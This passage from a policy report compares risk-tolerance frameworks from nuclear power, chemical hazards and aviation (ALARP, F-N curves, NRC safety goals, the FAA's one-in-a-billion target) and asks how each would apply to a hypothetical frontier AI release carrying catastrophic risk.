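Even the largest factor justifies spending only some millions of dollars a year to eliminate a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a thousand deaths. Whether the developer could use that factor is debatable. Each person's risk is so low that the rules of thumb suggest a factor of 2 or less, but HSE also requires companies to consider how severe a major accident could be, and a higher potential toll supports a higher factor.

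Counting only deaths understates the benefit. HSE and ONR also include other savings, such as the avoided costs of evacuation, clean-up and wider economic damage. If the catastrophe would cause $100 billion of damage as well as the deaths, eliminating a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of it would be worth another $10 million a year before applying any factor.

The result depends most on the probability, which is the figure developers know least about. If the true yearly chance were 1 in 100, the perfect safeguard would justify spending up to $1.37 billion a year, counting only the deaths. HSE expects companies to vary their assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes. For catastrophic risk from AI, the conclusion could change completely within the range of estimates that informed people find plausible, so the calculation alone cannot show that a developer has done enough.

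### What the duty would mean for AI safeguards

Koessler and colleagues list ALARP (keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable") among the criteria that could apply to AI, and they treat how much weight to give the cost of safeguards as a value judgement. The difficulties of applying ALARP depend on the safeguard.

Misuse filters are programs that screen a model's requests and answers for dangerous content. Suppose a filter costs $5 million a year to run, including the cost of handling harmless requests that it blocks by mistake. If it halved the risk of the hypothetical release, a factor of 10 would justify spending up to $6.85 million, so the developer would have to install it. If it reduced the risk by only a tenth, the limit would be $1.37 million and the developer could leave it out. Testers can measure what share of sample requests a filter blocks, but measuring how many attacks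 it would prevent is much harder, because a determined attacker may rephrase a request or use another model.

The burden of proof partly resolves this problem. An employer must show that a precaution is not reasonably practicable, so a developer could not omit a filter merely because nobody had measured its effect. HSE also becomes more cautious as uncertainty grows, and when an event's likelihood is highly uncertain, it assumes the event will happen and concentrates on the consequences. This is a good way to decide which dangers need safeguards, but it doesn't show clearly when to stop adding them. If the thousand deaths were certain each year, preventing them would be worth $13.7 billion a year, and almost any filter with some chance of working would seem justified.

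A filter can also move danger from one group to another. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* describes a company that stores a hazardous substance in drums instead of a large tank. The neighbours are safer, but the workers who change the drums are in more danger, and the company must take that into account. Similarly, a filter that blocked all questions about software flaws would hinder attackers but leave some defenders less able to protect their networks.

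Weight security means protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from theft. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters, so good filters reduce risk much less if the weights are poorly protected. A regulator assessing weight security would normally start from good practice, but Ziosi and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI, and most existing AI standards were written for narrower systems. They also warn that some emerging safety practices may undermine established risk management. Even if every developer followed a practice, it would not be good practice in ONR's sense unless it was strong enough to satisfy the duty.

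A regulator can still draw on other fields. Banks, armed forces and other organisations have long experience of protecting secrets, and the Taskforce criticises the nuclear industry for neglecting good practice from elsewhere. The borrowed measures would have to suit the threat, because security that stops ordinary criminals may not stop a hostile state. Where AI safety has no close parallel, the developer would have to work through the options and explain its choice. ONR treats this kind of reasoning as especially important for new and complex risks.

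Staged release gives a model first to a small group of vetted users and widens access as evidence accumulates. It fits the ALARP approach well, because ONR encourages operators to take quick, partial measures while they prepare fuller ones. Its main drawback may be that other people have to wait for benefits such as faster medical research. In an ALARP assessment, though, companies normally count only the costs they bear themselves. ONR considers that it has no authority to weigh national concerns such as "keeping the lights on".

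HSE gives a similar reason for limiting what companies may consider. A railway operator setting fares need not consider whether higher fares would lead passengers to travel by car, which is more dangerous, because it does not control their choices. The government may consider that question. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse a weak safeguard by arguing that a less careful rival would otherwise win its customers. The argument might be correct, but the developer has a strong interest in believing it, and a government is better placed to judge it. But a regulator that may consider only the developer's own costs could insist on restrictions that do the public more harm than good.

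ONR lets a power station operator count profit lost during an outage as a cost of a safety measure, provided that the measure really causes the loss. If AI developers could do the same, delaying a model that would earn $1 million in profit a day by two weeks would cost $14 million, more than the $13.7 million that a perfect safeguard could justify for a year. The more profitable the model, the shorter the delay that the duty could require. This is a serious weakness when developers expect enormous profits from being first.

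HSE's rules only partly solve the problem. A company may not skip a precaution on the grounds that it cannot afford it. HSE also disregards several uncertain commercial gains from safety measures, such as a better reputation or extra sales that depend on the market. A regulator could reasonably exclude speculative losses of market position for the same reason, but ordinary lost profit would still count.

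Delay alone also achieves little in the hypothetical case. Waiting one month avoids a twelfth of the yearly risk, which is worth about $1.1 million even with a factor of 10. The case for waiting is stronger if the developer uses the time to finish a safeguard that will protect people for years. Once the safeguard is in place, the developer would need a good reason to remove it. HSE regards relaxing existing controls as exceptional, and gives the example of new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought. A competitor's decision to drop its own safeguard would not be such evidence.

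### Is ALARP too vague or too strict?

Critics object that nobody can know in advance what "reasonably practicable" means. Two competent inspectors may disagree, and a company may learn whether it has done enough only in court. Defenders reply that a detailed rule can soon go out of date, whereas a general duty becomes stricter as better safeguards appear. They add that the duty makes a company explain why it did not reduce the risk further.

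*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online forum post that compares safety targets for bridges, aircraft and other technologies, recommends ALARP for AI because it does not depend on a precise estimate of risk. Its author fears that numerical rules would encourage companies to produce "fake low probabilities". But the size of the risk still affects how much effort is reasonable, so a developer that thinks its model is nearly harmless will conclude that it has little left to do. In the nuclear industry, experienced inspectors can draw on decades of guidance and court decisions to challenge such a conclusion. Without a comparable regulator for AI, a vague duty would leave most of the judgement to the developer.

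The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce makes the opposite complaint, that under ALARP each new power station sets a higher standard for the next, whether or not the risk has grown. It also says operators often pay for unnecessary precautions because arguing with the regulator would take longer. When a company proposed a proven reactor design for Britain, some inspectors objected to the position of its spent fuel pool. One alternative they raised was a 230-metre ramp, which would have meant redesigning the whole site. ONR accepted the original design only after much additional time and expense.

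This is good evidence that regulators can apply the duty badly, but weaker evidence against the duty itself, because the test should rule out a ramp with a grossly disproportionate cost. The Taskforce agrees that the framework can be highly effective when people interpret it properly, and reports that Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million on one programme by arguing successfully for more proportionate earthquake protection. Nuclear operators also have a long record of accidents and component failures to learn from. Frontier AI developers have much less of this experience, so they have less reason to be confident that an extra precaution is unnecessary.

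The Taskforce nevertheless wants to replace the "gross disproportion" test with a proportionality test. It cites a Supreme Court judgment in which Lord Mance called the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the law, though lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding. Under the proposed test, a regulator would also consider whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity. If the test were applied to AI, a developer could cite a model's public benefits when arguing against a safeguard or a delay, which the present approach largely prevents.

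In March 2026 the UK government agreed to legislate on proportionality and promised to consult on options that would not weaken protection for workers and the public. It also appointed a panel to reconsider tolerable risk in the nuclear industry, but did not ask it to revise HSE's general framework or figures. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers asked in *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) how far the wider nuclear reforms might reduce regulators' independence.

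## Should one disaster that kills a thousand people count for more than a thousand separate deaths?

Limits on individual risk don't account for whether an activity's victims die one at a time or all together. Regulators of chemical plants and similar hazards therefore also examine societal risk, the chance that an activity kills many people in one event. They usually use an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people.

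### Drawing the curve

Suppose that a chemical site could have four kinds of accident:

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Chance per year | Chance per year of N or more deaths (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01111 |
| Fire | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00111 |
| Explosion | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00011 |
| Toxic cloud | 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 |

To fill in the last column, an analyst starts with the frequency of the worst accident and adds those of the others one at a time. An explosion and a toxic cloud would each kill at least 50 people, so F at 50 deaths is 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,000 a year. Plotting F against N gives a curve that steps down as the number of deaths grows. Both axes normally have logarithmic scales, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, because rare and deadly accidents would be invisible on an ordinary graph.

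To get the expected number of deaths from the curve, add up F for every whole number of deaths from 1 to 200, which gives 0.027 a year. An accident that kills 50 people enters this sum 50 times, so the total is the same as multiplying each accident's deaths by its chance and adding the results.

Regulators set a limit by drawing a criterion line on the graph, usually with this formula:

F = C / N^a

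Here C is the highest frequency allowed for accidents that kill one or more people, and a is the slope, which determines how quickly the limit falls as deaths increase. An activity passes if no part of its curve is above the line.

With a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that F × N is then the same everywhere on the line. A single possible accident therefore gets the same allowance of expected deaths whatever its size, and in this common sense the line is neutral about large disasters. With a slope of 2, such an accident must be 100 times rarer. One accident that kills 1,000 people then counts as much as a million accidents that kill one person each, so each death in the disaster counts 1,000 times as much as a separate death.

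### Three national criteria

These lines come from a curve that F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, published in 1967. Farmer set a maximum frequency for reactor accidents of each size, measuring size by the amount of radioactive iodine released rather than by deaths.

Britain's criterion pairs one death toll with one frequency. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from HSE's studies of Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where industrial installations posed a danger to people living nearby. Parliament discussed the studies and, after safety improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

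The Canvey precedent is less exact than the criterion suggests. The 1992 edition of HSE's nuclear guidance, which ONR now publishes, puts the risk at Canvey after improvements at about 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that could cause more than 1,500 casualties. HSE later used the same frequency for a much smaller accident, although the sizes of the two accidents are not directly comparable if "casualties" includes injured people. Sites that exceed the limit are also not automatically banned. In the 2000s, HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it, counting people harmed as well as killed.

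The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites is a full line with a slope of 2:

F = 10⁻³ / N²

The Dutch risk line allows accidents that kill 10 or more people once in 100,000 years and accidents that kill 100 or more once in 10 million years. Dutch interest in numerical limits grew after serious industrial accidents in the 1970s, because the country was crowded and factories often stood close to housing. The line was never a hard legal limit, and *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, from the Dutch public safety institute (NIPV), describes it as an orienting value. According to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, a new Environment Act, in force since January 2024, replaces this test with "attention areas" for fires, explosions and toxic clouds.

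Hong Kong is even more crowded, with 6,880 people per square kilometre of land in 2019. Its government adopted interim guidelines in 1990 and the present ones in 1993. The guidelines, which the Planning Department publishes, use two lines to divide risks into three regions much like HSE's. The permitted frequency drops abruptly at 1,000 deaths, to once in a billion years for anything deadlier.

Hung and Lee (2020), in *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong*, explain that the cut-off keeps dangerous installations away from crowded areas, and new housing away from the installations. They call an accident with a frequency below one in a billion a year "effectively non-credible", so the cut-off is close to a ban. The cut-off was part of a wider programme in which the government moved oil and explosives depots and installed equipment to absorb chlorine leaks at water treatment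 works. The number of people facing an individual risk above 1 in 100,000 a year from such installations fell from about 83,000 in 1987 to zero by 2000.

### Applying the lines to the hypothetical release

The hypothetical AI release has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people. It passes the British criterion as HSE words it, because its chance of killing at least 50 people is below 1 in 5,000. But that test treats a disaster with 1,000 deaths no differently from one with 50. Extending the British point to larger accidents with a slope of 1 gives C = 50/5,000 = 0.01. At 1,000 deaths, the limit is therefore:

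0.01 ÷ 1,000 = 1/100,000 a year

The release fails this test tenfold, even though it was 340,000 times below HSE's limit on individual risk to the public. The other lines are stricter:

| Criterion | Highest frequency allowed at 1,000 deaths | How far the release exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| British point, extended with slope 1 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 10 times |
| British point, extended with slope 2 | 1 in 2 million a year | 200 times |
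| Dutch guideline | 1 in a billion a year | 100,000 times |
| Hong Kong cut-off (above 1,000 deaths) | 1 in a billion a year | 100,000 times, with one more death |

Extending a line from the British point is an assumption, and the choice of starting point matters as much as the slope. If all 1,500 casualties in the older Canvey figure were deaths, a line through that point with a slope of 1 would allow a frequency of 3 in 10,000 at 1,000 deaths, and the release would pass.

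A more serious difficulty is that regulators made these criteria for single industrial sites. HSE warns that its own criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. If each of Britain's 1,400 major hazard sites had the highest risk that the extended line allows, the country's yearly chance of an industrial disaster killing 1,000 or more people would be about 1 in 70. Most sites are presumably far safer, but the calculation shows how strict a single site's limit becomes when it is applied to an activity that serves a whole country.

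In *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use* (2025), Mark Schaerlaekens, an official in the Flemish government, objects to applying one technology's risk criteria to another. Dutch analysts had concluded that Schiphol airport exceeded the societal risk limit for hazardous installations. Schaerlaekens replies that larger activities naturally carry larger societal risks, and that an airport has different benefits and alternatives from a chemical plant. By this argument, an AI release could fail the test for a chemical plant and still be acceptable.

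Considering the alternatives can also justify a stricter limit. HSE uses different criteria when it advises on new housing near a chemical plant, because refusing permission is cheaper than making an existing neighbourhood safer. An unreleased model resembles the proposed housing, provided that waiting or limiting access would not sacrifice large benefits. Hong Kong could set a severe limit partly because it could move a depot to a remote bay. An AI developer can't move a widely available model away from people, so it would have to rely on safeguards or restrict access.

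Any F-N curve also depends on which accidents the analyst includes. Hung and Lee describe a dispute over a proposed aviation fuel depot for Hong Kong's airport. The assessors had recognized that a tank might suddenly lose all its fuel, which could overflow the containment wall and kill people at a nearby steel mill. They left this out of the calculation because they considered it so unlikely. The mill's owner challenged the approval and lost in two courts, but in 2006 the Court of Final Appeal ruled in the owner's favor and cancelled the permit. An AI developer could similarly make a release look much safer by dismissing a route to disaster as too remote to include.

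### Reasons to count large disasters more heavily

A disaster that kills a thousand people can do damage that a thousand separate deaths would not. If a thousand injured people arrive at once at hospitals that can treat only a hundred, some will die of injuries that doctors could otherwise have treated. A town may lose many of its parents, teachers and doctors in one day. People may also stop trusting the regulator or the technology, even where the technology is safe. NIPV, in its account of the Dutch guideline, says that societal risk can be used to measure social disruption.

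Schaerlaekens draws a different defence from the work of the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who proposed three rules in order of priority: dismiss extremely remote possibilities, then avoid catastrophes, and only then minimise expected deaths. These rules support the Flemish criterion for hazardous sites, which sets a maximum number of casualties regardless of how likely the accident is. Critics object that this gives a company no credit for making its worst accident less likely. Rescher's rules also require someone to decide which catastrophes are realistic, which is often the point in dispute with AI.

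The main argument against giving disasters extra weight is that each death matters equally, since someone who dies alone loses as much as someone who dies among a thousand others. Suppose a government can fund only one of two measures. The first would eliminate a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, preventing 10 expected deaths a year. The second would prevent 20 separate deaths a year. If the government weighted accidents by the square of their deaths, the first measure would score 10,000 and the second only 20. Choosing the first would result in an average of ten more deaths a year, so supporters of the weighting need to identify a benefit large enough to justify those deaths.

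A disaster that kills a thousand people can do more damage to society than a thousand separate deaths, but analysts can account for some of that damage without giving each death extra weight. They can include deaths caused by full hospitals in the disaster's death toll, and add the costs of evacuation, lost production and rebuilding separately. If they also multiply the deaths to allow for social disruption, they may count the same harm twice. Loss of trust is harder to measure, but it could be large.

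Even so, the number of deaths may be a poor guide to this wider damage. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) considered proposals to make an accident's social cost proportional to N^α, where N is the number of deaths and an α above 1 gives extra weight to large accidents. Based on several empirical studies, it found too little justification for using any function of the number of deaths. One reason is that accidents act as signals of future trouble. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, but it increased public opposition to nuclear power and led to stricter regulation across the industry.

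This objection could matter a great deal for AI. A biological attack that killed five people with a model's help might reveal that many other people could now do the same. It could do more harm to society than a much deadlier accident whose familiar cause engineers knew how to fix. A formula based only on the number of deaths, N, would get this comparison wrong whatever exponent it applied to N.

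### Why F-N lines can give inconsistent answers

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that the lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Whether an activity passes depends only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the line. If the line has a slope of 1, an activity that follows it from 1 to 1,000 deaths has about 7.5 times as many expected deaths as an activity with a single possible accident on the line, but both get the same result.

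Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, demonstrate the inconsistency with two systems and the line F = 1/N. The first system has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people. The second has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100. Both are exactly at the limit:

0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.01 × 100 = 1

If two systems are each just tolerable, they should also be just tolerable together when their combined limit is the sum of their separate limits, 2/N. In the combined system, accidents that kill 10 or more people happen 0.11 times a year, against a limit of 0.2. Those that kill 100 or more happen 0.01 times a year, against a limit of 0.02. The combined system therefore reaches at most 55 per cent of its limit. Its operator could increase the frequency of every accident by about 80 per cent and still pass, although neither system alone had room for any increase.

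Judging the combined system against the original line creates the opposite problem, because two systems that pass separately fail together. At 10 deaths, their combined frequency is 0.11, which is above the limit of 0.1. Either way, the result depends on how someone divides the activities. That is awkward for AI, where a regulator could assess each version of a model separately or treat all of a company's models as one activity.

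Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, or average harm, instead. An analyst gives each possible accident a harm score, multiplies it by the accident's frequency and adds up the results. This avoids the inconsistency because the harm from two independent systems is the sum of their separate totals. A regulator could still draw F-N curves to see whether the danger comes from many small accidents or a few enormous ones. HSE acknowledges drawbacks in the method but considers it a helpful tool "if used sensibly". Schaerlaekens argues that common criteria can make decisions more transparent and predictable.

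Anyone using the average-harm method must still decide how much extra weight, if any, to give a large disaster. With no extra weight, a perfect safeguard against the hypothetical release is worth $1.37 million a year at the American value of a statistical life. If harm rises with the number of deaths to the power of 1.5, the safeguard is worth about $43 million a year. If harm rises with the square of the number of deaths, it is worth $1.37 billion a year.

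British policy allows some extra weight for mass deaths but doesn't set an exponent. Guidance quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* advises that judgements about gross disproportion should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Inspectors' rules of thumb multiply the benefits of protecting the public by up to 10. Even if the full factor of 10 were meant to account for mass deaths, it would correspond to an exponent of only about 1.33 for a disaster that kills 1,000 people, compared with 2 in the Dutch line.

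## How did nuclear power and aviation arrive at their numerical targets?

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation worked backwards from the harm they wanted to prevent to the technical failures that could cause it, because engineers cannot tell from a limit on deaths how reliable a cooling pump or a flight computer must be. The regulators chose round numbers for their targets, partly by judgement, and then spent decades learning how to use them.

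### How safe should a reactor be?

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but doesn't define it. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that early regulators could not estimate how likely a reactor accident was. They imagined severe accidents, made cautious assumptions about them and required several layers of protection, but nobody worked out how much risk remained.

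People proposed numerical targets for reactor safety before they had a good way to calculate the risk. F. R. Farmer published his curve for reactor accidents in 1967. In 1973, staff at the NRC's predecessor suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The first full method for calculating the risk from American reactors appeared only in 1975.

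After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain how safe it wanted plants to be. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards drafted trial goals the next year. They gave extra weight to accidents with many early deaths, using a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2. If the coefficient is applied as an exponent to the number of deaths, an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths. The NRC's final policy has no such weighting.

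The NRC tested a draft policy for two years and adopted the final version in 1986. The first of its two qualitative goals is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual. The second is that their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

Two numerical objectives support these goals. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the plant's cancer risk should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes. With American death rates from the 1980s, the yearly limits per person are:

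Prompt death: 5/10,000 × 0.001 = 5 in 10 million

Cancer death: 2/1,000 × 0.001 = 2 in a million

These figures are half and twice HSE's broadly acceptable level. The NRC thought such a small addition would give people living near a plant no special reason for concern. It also said a larger addition would not necessarily be significant, so 0.1 per cent was a cautious choice, not an established threshold. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, regulators have not updated the 1980s death rates behind the figures.

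The objectives, like HSE's limits on individual risk, do not depend on how many people a plant endangers, as the advisory committee pointed out about the cancer objective in 1985. The hypothetical AI release would therefore pass, with a risk of prompt death about 1/1,700 of the limit.

### From deaths to damaged reactors

Estimating deaths around a plant requires assumptions about the weather, the evacuation and where people live. The NRC therefore uses simpler targets for the reactor itself. Severe damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. The advisory committee also recommended that, if the core did melt, the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be below 1 in 10. Together these give:

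1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000 per reactor-year

The 1986 policy had suggested a stricter guideline of at most one large release in a million reactor-years, without defining "large". NRC staff spent years looking for a definition. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the NRC ended the work. It later adopted a limit of one in 100,000 reactor-years for large *early* releases, which happen before people nearby can evacuate. Existing risk studies suggested that this was strict enough to meet the objective for prompt deaths.

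None of these targets is a legal limit. Travers (2001), then head of the NRC's staff, wrote in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy "was not a regulation". The NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the detailed regulations. In 1990 the commissioners decided that risk calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. According to a staff paper from the NRC (1998), they told staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough" and to judge whether the regulations as a whole were adequate.

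The numbers matter most when the NRC wants to impose a new requirement on existing plants. Unless the change is needed for adequate protection, the NRC must show that it would increase safety substantially and justify its cost. Cutting the yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 10,000 or more clearly counts as substantial. This test gives operators some protection against the ever-rising standards that British critics blame on ALARP. When an operator proposes a change to a plant whose core-damage risk is already above the target, the NRC expects the change not to increase that risk.

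The goals also leave out important harms, since they count deaths but not contaminated land. NRC staff noted that the 1986 Chernobyl accident had shown how badly contamination could damage a society. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC considered changing its policy on economic damage but decided only to improve its cost-benefit guidance.

### The record so far

By the mid-2020s, the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. In that time, five large power reactors suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, or 2.5 times the rate the American target allows. Counting Fukushima as a single accident gives about one per 6,700, and including partial meltdowns at smaller, early reactors would raise the rate.

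This does not show that American plants miss the target. Only Three Mile Island was in the United States, and it happened before the NRC set the target. American reactors have run for nearly 5,000 reactor-years, and a true rate of exactly one accident in 10,000 reactor-years would give about a 40 per cent chance of at least one in that time. The record is also far too short to test a target of one large early release in 100,000 reactor-years, so confidence that plants meet it has to come mainly from calculations.

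Such calculations can go wrong when failures share a cause. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled the power supplies of several reactors at once. An analyst who treated those failures as independent would have multiplied their probabilities and underestimated the risk of their happening together.

### Where one in a billion came from

Aviation's best-known target is one in a billion per flight hour. It applies to each failure condition that could cause a catastrophe, such as losing control of the aircraft's pitch, and not to the aircraft as a whole. British regulators developed the figure from their work on Concorde in the 1960s. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, also known as AC 25.1309-1B, retraces their reasoning:

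1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so the regulators limited such accidents to one in 10 million hours in total.
3. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard was impractical. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share.

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

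In effect, the regulators wanted the systems on new aircraft to be no worse than those on aircraft already flying. The figure of 100 was assumed rather than counted. The FAA adopted the resulting target in 1982 and has kept it because aircraft designed by these methods have been acceptably safe in service.

The FAA stresses that the figure is not a goal for the accident rate. Suppose 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, for a total of 300 million hours. A single failure condition exactly at the limit would cause an average of 0.3 catastrophes over the life of the fleet, but 100 such conditions would cause 30. An acceptable safety record therefore depends on most failure conditions being much rarer than the limit allows.

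The guidance permits less serious failures to happen more often:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
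| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

"Multiple" means two or more, so the scale puts a crash that kills two people in the same class as one that kills 500.

### Why one failure must never be enough

No single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe. Designers must assume that any one component will fail during a flight, and show that the aircraft could survive. The FAA makes an exception only where any experienced person would agree that a failure would not happen, and it does not let manufacturers use a probability calculation to prove this.

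This rule leads manufacturers to install backups, which also make it possible to support a figure as small as one in a billion. Suppose that two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail during a one-hour flight is:

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

Engineers can measure the failure rate of each system and calculate the chance that both fail. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, such as a fire or a shared power supply, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times the limit. The FAA therefore treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

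A backup that has failed without anyone noticing provides no protection. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that accompanied the new guidance, tightened the requirements for these hidden failures. Manufacturers must eliminate them where practical and limit how long any others can go undetected. The rule revised criteria dating from 1970, and an advisory group had recommended many of the changes by 2010.

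### How an assumption defeated the number

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. On both flights, false readings from a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow had activated MCAS.

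Boeing had classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", not "catastrophic". The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report from the US accident investigation agency, traces this to an assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it had not simulated a faulty sensor, so the pilots never faced the other alarms that such a fault would set off.

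In the Lion Air accident, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes while the crew dealt with false airspeed and altitude readings. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the automatic system and landed. So the assumption was sometimes correct, but an aircraft is not safe if whether it crashes depends on which crew is flying it.

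The classification mattered because a "major" failure is allowed to be 10,000 times as likely as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures does not apply to it. Indonesian investigators concluded that the design relied too heavily on one sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Their report, as quoted by AirInsight, said the "major" rating also meant Boeing did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously. Boeing was comparing the failure's probability with the wrong limit, so calculating it more precisely would not have corrected the mistake.

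The FAA still does not ask manufacturers to estimate the probability of crew error, because it does not consider this feasible. In its 2024 guidance, it instead tells them to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can act in time. If crews can't do this, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

### Why software has no failure rate target

A pump wears out, and engineers can measure how often that happens. Software does not wear out. It contains any design faults from the start, and a fault causes an error only when particular inputs trigger it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how much testing it would take to measure a very low failure rate. Their example was a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission:

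10 hours ÷ 1/1,000,000,000 = 10 billion hours

At a rate of one failure per ten billion hours, one copy of a system would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years. Aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours is ten times looser, but 10,000 copies would still need more than 11 years on average to produce a failure. Even then, a single failure would give only a crude estimate of the rate.

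Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. The first is to fix each fault testers find and use the improvement so far to predict future reliability. For one experimental program, this method required removing 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have several teams write separate versions of a program and use the answer most versions give. But the teams may make similar mistakes, and proving that their versions fail independently is as impractical as testing one version.

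The FAA therefore relies on a process it calls development assurance. The manufacturer sets out what the software must do, checks that these requirements are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. The worse the consequences of a failure, the more rigorous this work must be. The process gives the FAA good reason to trust the software, but it does not produce a failure rate. It also depends on the requirements being right, since software can meet all its requirements and still cause a crash.

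This approach would be hard to transfer to frontier AI models. Developers train a model on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so reviewers cannot trace each behaviour to a written requirement. They can inspect how a developer trains, tests and protects a model, but this provides weaker evidence than the checks used for flight software.

### Could the same methods work for frontier AI?

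Numerical targets became workable in nuclear power and aviation because regulators had:

- systems with clear boundaries
- data from years of operation
- the independence and expertise to check a company's analysis
- decades in which to revise their methods.

Engineers can list the failures that would endanger an airliner because its functions are known, but they can't do the same for a general-purpose AI model because its users keep finding new things to do with it. Nobody can divide a total risk among the possible causes of a catastrophe without knowing roughly how many there are. Aviation's calculations also leave out sabotage, whereas deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers from AI. An attacker can keep trying until every safeguard fails at once, so multiplying the safeguards' ordinary failure rates would greatly understate the risk. Targets would be more realistic for narrower parts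 of the problem, such as how often an emergency shutdown mechanism fails.

AI developers can also collect very little evidence about catastrophes, though they can collect a great deal about failed filters and minor misuse. They replace their models quickly, so evidence about one model may not apply to the next. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought together AI experts and people from the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss risk thresholds. According to the OECD's account, some participants warned against relying on the analogy with those industries because frontier AI is new, general-purpose and constantly changing, with few past incidents to learn from. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

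History supports that reply up to a point. Farmer and the American regulators proposed numbers before they had good methods or data. But the NRC did not adopt its goals until 1986, after it had a method for calculating risk and a serious accident to learn from, and it still refused to make them licensing standards. The nuclear example is a good argument for proposing provisional targets for AI and using them to guide research, but a much weaker argument for approving a model because its developer has calculated a low enough risk.

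Independent regulators can refuse to license a reactor or certify an aircraft, and their engineers can challenge a company's calculations. These powers are not always enough, as when the FAA accepted Boeing's assumption about pilots for the 737 MAX. The accident investigators worked for separate agencies, so they had no need to defend that decision. Some governments now test frontier models, but no regulator has an established method for checking a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk.

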